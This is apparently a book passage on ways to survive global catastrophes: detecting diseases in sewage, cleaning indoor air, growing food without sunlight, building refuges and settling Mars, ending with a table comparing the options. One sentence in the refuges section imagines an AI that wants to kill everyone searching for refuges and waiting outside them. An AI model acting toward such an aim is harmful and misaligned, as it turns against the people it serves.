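Health agencies can look for new diseases by reading the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. This is especially useful against a disease that infects people long before they feel ill, since doctors would notice it too late. If infections double every four days, an agency that finds the disease 20 days sooner finds it five doublings earlier, when there are a thirty-second as many cases, though this helps little if nobody acts on the warning.

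Cleaning indoor air slows the spread of an airborne disease even before anyone has identified it. Filters remove particles from the air, and certain ultraviolet lamps kill microbes in it. Suppose each infected person infects three others, all through the air. If cleaner air prevents 70% of those infections, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. If it prevents half, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. Equipment in offices and schools won't stop people from infecting their families at home, and it does nothing about a disease that spreads through blood or food.

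An attacker could choose a disease that these defences don't stop, but would then have to give up many of the fastest-spreading ones. The equipment would also reduce ordinary colds and influenza, so it is easier to justify than protection that only a catastrophe would test.

### Food without sunlight

In a nuclear winter, or after a huge eruption or asteroid impact, hunger might kill most of the survivors. A person can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so a stockpile to feed 8.2 billion people for five years would need about 9 billion tonnes, roughly three years of the world's grain harvest. At $250 a tonne, it would cost over $2 trillion. Even the worst nuclear winter would leave some harvest, so the real need would be smaller, but governments are unlikely to store anything close to what is needed.

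A cheaper plan is to prepare foods that need little or no sunlight. Farmers could move hardy crops towards the equator and grow seaweed, which copes well with dim light. Factories could turn wood into sugar, or feed natural gas to bacteria that people can eat. Companies already make some of these foods on a small scale, but it is unclear whether anyone could expand production within a few months while trade was breaking down and the war had destroyed many of the factories. Governments could reduce that uncertainty fairly cheaply by testing a few factory conversions now.

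Seed banks protect against the gradual loss of crop varieties. When the Syrian civil war cut researchers off from their seed collection near Aleppo, they rebuilt it with duplicates they had stored in a vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen.

### Refuges

A refuge protects a small group of people who could rebuild after a disaster. Karim Jebari, whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite, proposed underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. People have to be inside before an outbreak is detected, because anyone who entered afterwards might bring in the infection.

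Nick Beckstead argued that extra refuges would add little protection, since submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide some. He has a good point about a disease that only people carry. But submarines must eventually return for food, and their crew members are too few and too similar to start a lasting population. A purpose-built refuge could hold men and women of different ages, along with seeds, tools and instructions for using them.

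Refuges are less useful against an enemy that plans, because an AI or a group that wanted to kill everyone could look for the refuges and wait outside. Refuges also wouldn't help much against mirror bacteria, because the occupants would eventually have to come out into contaminated soil.

### Settling other planets

A settlement on Mars could survive a disaster that reached every part of the Earth, such as a poison spread through the atmosphere. But it would be a backup only if it could make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts. A self-sufficient settlement would be a far larger project than the International Space Station, which has cost more than $100 billion, usually houses about seven people and depends on regular deliveries.

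In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that most plans to settle Mars are premature. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, the soil contains toxic salts, and the thin air gives little protection from radiation. They also say that even an Earth damaged by nuclear war and climate change would be a better place to live than Mars. This is a strong argument for building refuges on Earth first, where a sealed bunker would have normal gravity and filters could clean the water and air from outside.

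The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a more serious objection in *Dark Skies* (2020). He thinks settling space could raise the risk of extinction, because settlements might fight one another, perhaps with redirected asteroids. Such wars are as speculative as the settlements, but distance could make the weapons harder to inspect than any on Earth. Even supporters of space settlement should expect it to provide little protection this century.

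### Comparing the options

The table includes the options from the previous section. "Reversible" means that people could undo the measure if it turned out badly.

| Option | Threats it covers | Cost | Typical failure | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying a technology | Harm from that technology | The benefits people give up or wait for | Someone else builds it | Fairly easily, but the lost time is gone |
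| Developing protection first | Threats that have a workable defence | Research funding | The weapon still arrives first | Funding easily, inventions hardly at all |
| Worldwide surveillance | Individuals and small groups | About $1.15 trillion a year at Bostrom's price, and privacy | A missed attacker, or abuse by rulers | Very hard if rulers want to keep it |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Pathogens made with ordered DNA | Low, mostly staff time and delayed orders | The attacker finds a careless supplier or another method | Easily |
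| Arms treaties | Rivalry between states | Inspections and limits on national forces | Cheating or withdrawal | Easily, sometimes too easily |
| World government | State rivalry, shared environmental damage and badly policed countries | National independence | A tyrant or narrow group takes control | Perhaps never |
| Voluntary AI agreements | Careless development | Low | Companies ignore them | Very easily |
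| Disease detection and clean air | Pandemics, especially airborne ones | Moderate | Officials react too late, or the disease spreads another way | Easily |
| Resilient food | Nuclear winter, eruptions and asteroid impacts | Low for plans and tests, very high for full stores | Trade and industry break down | Easily |
| Refuges | Pandemics and temporary loss of harvests | Moderate | Infection gets in, or supplies run out | Easily |
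| Space settlement | Disasters confined to the Earth | Enormous | The settlement still depends on the Earth | Hard once people have been born there |
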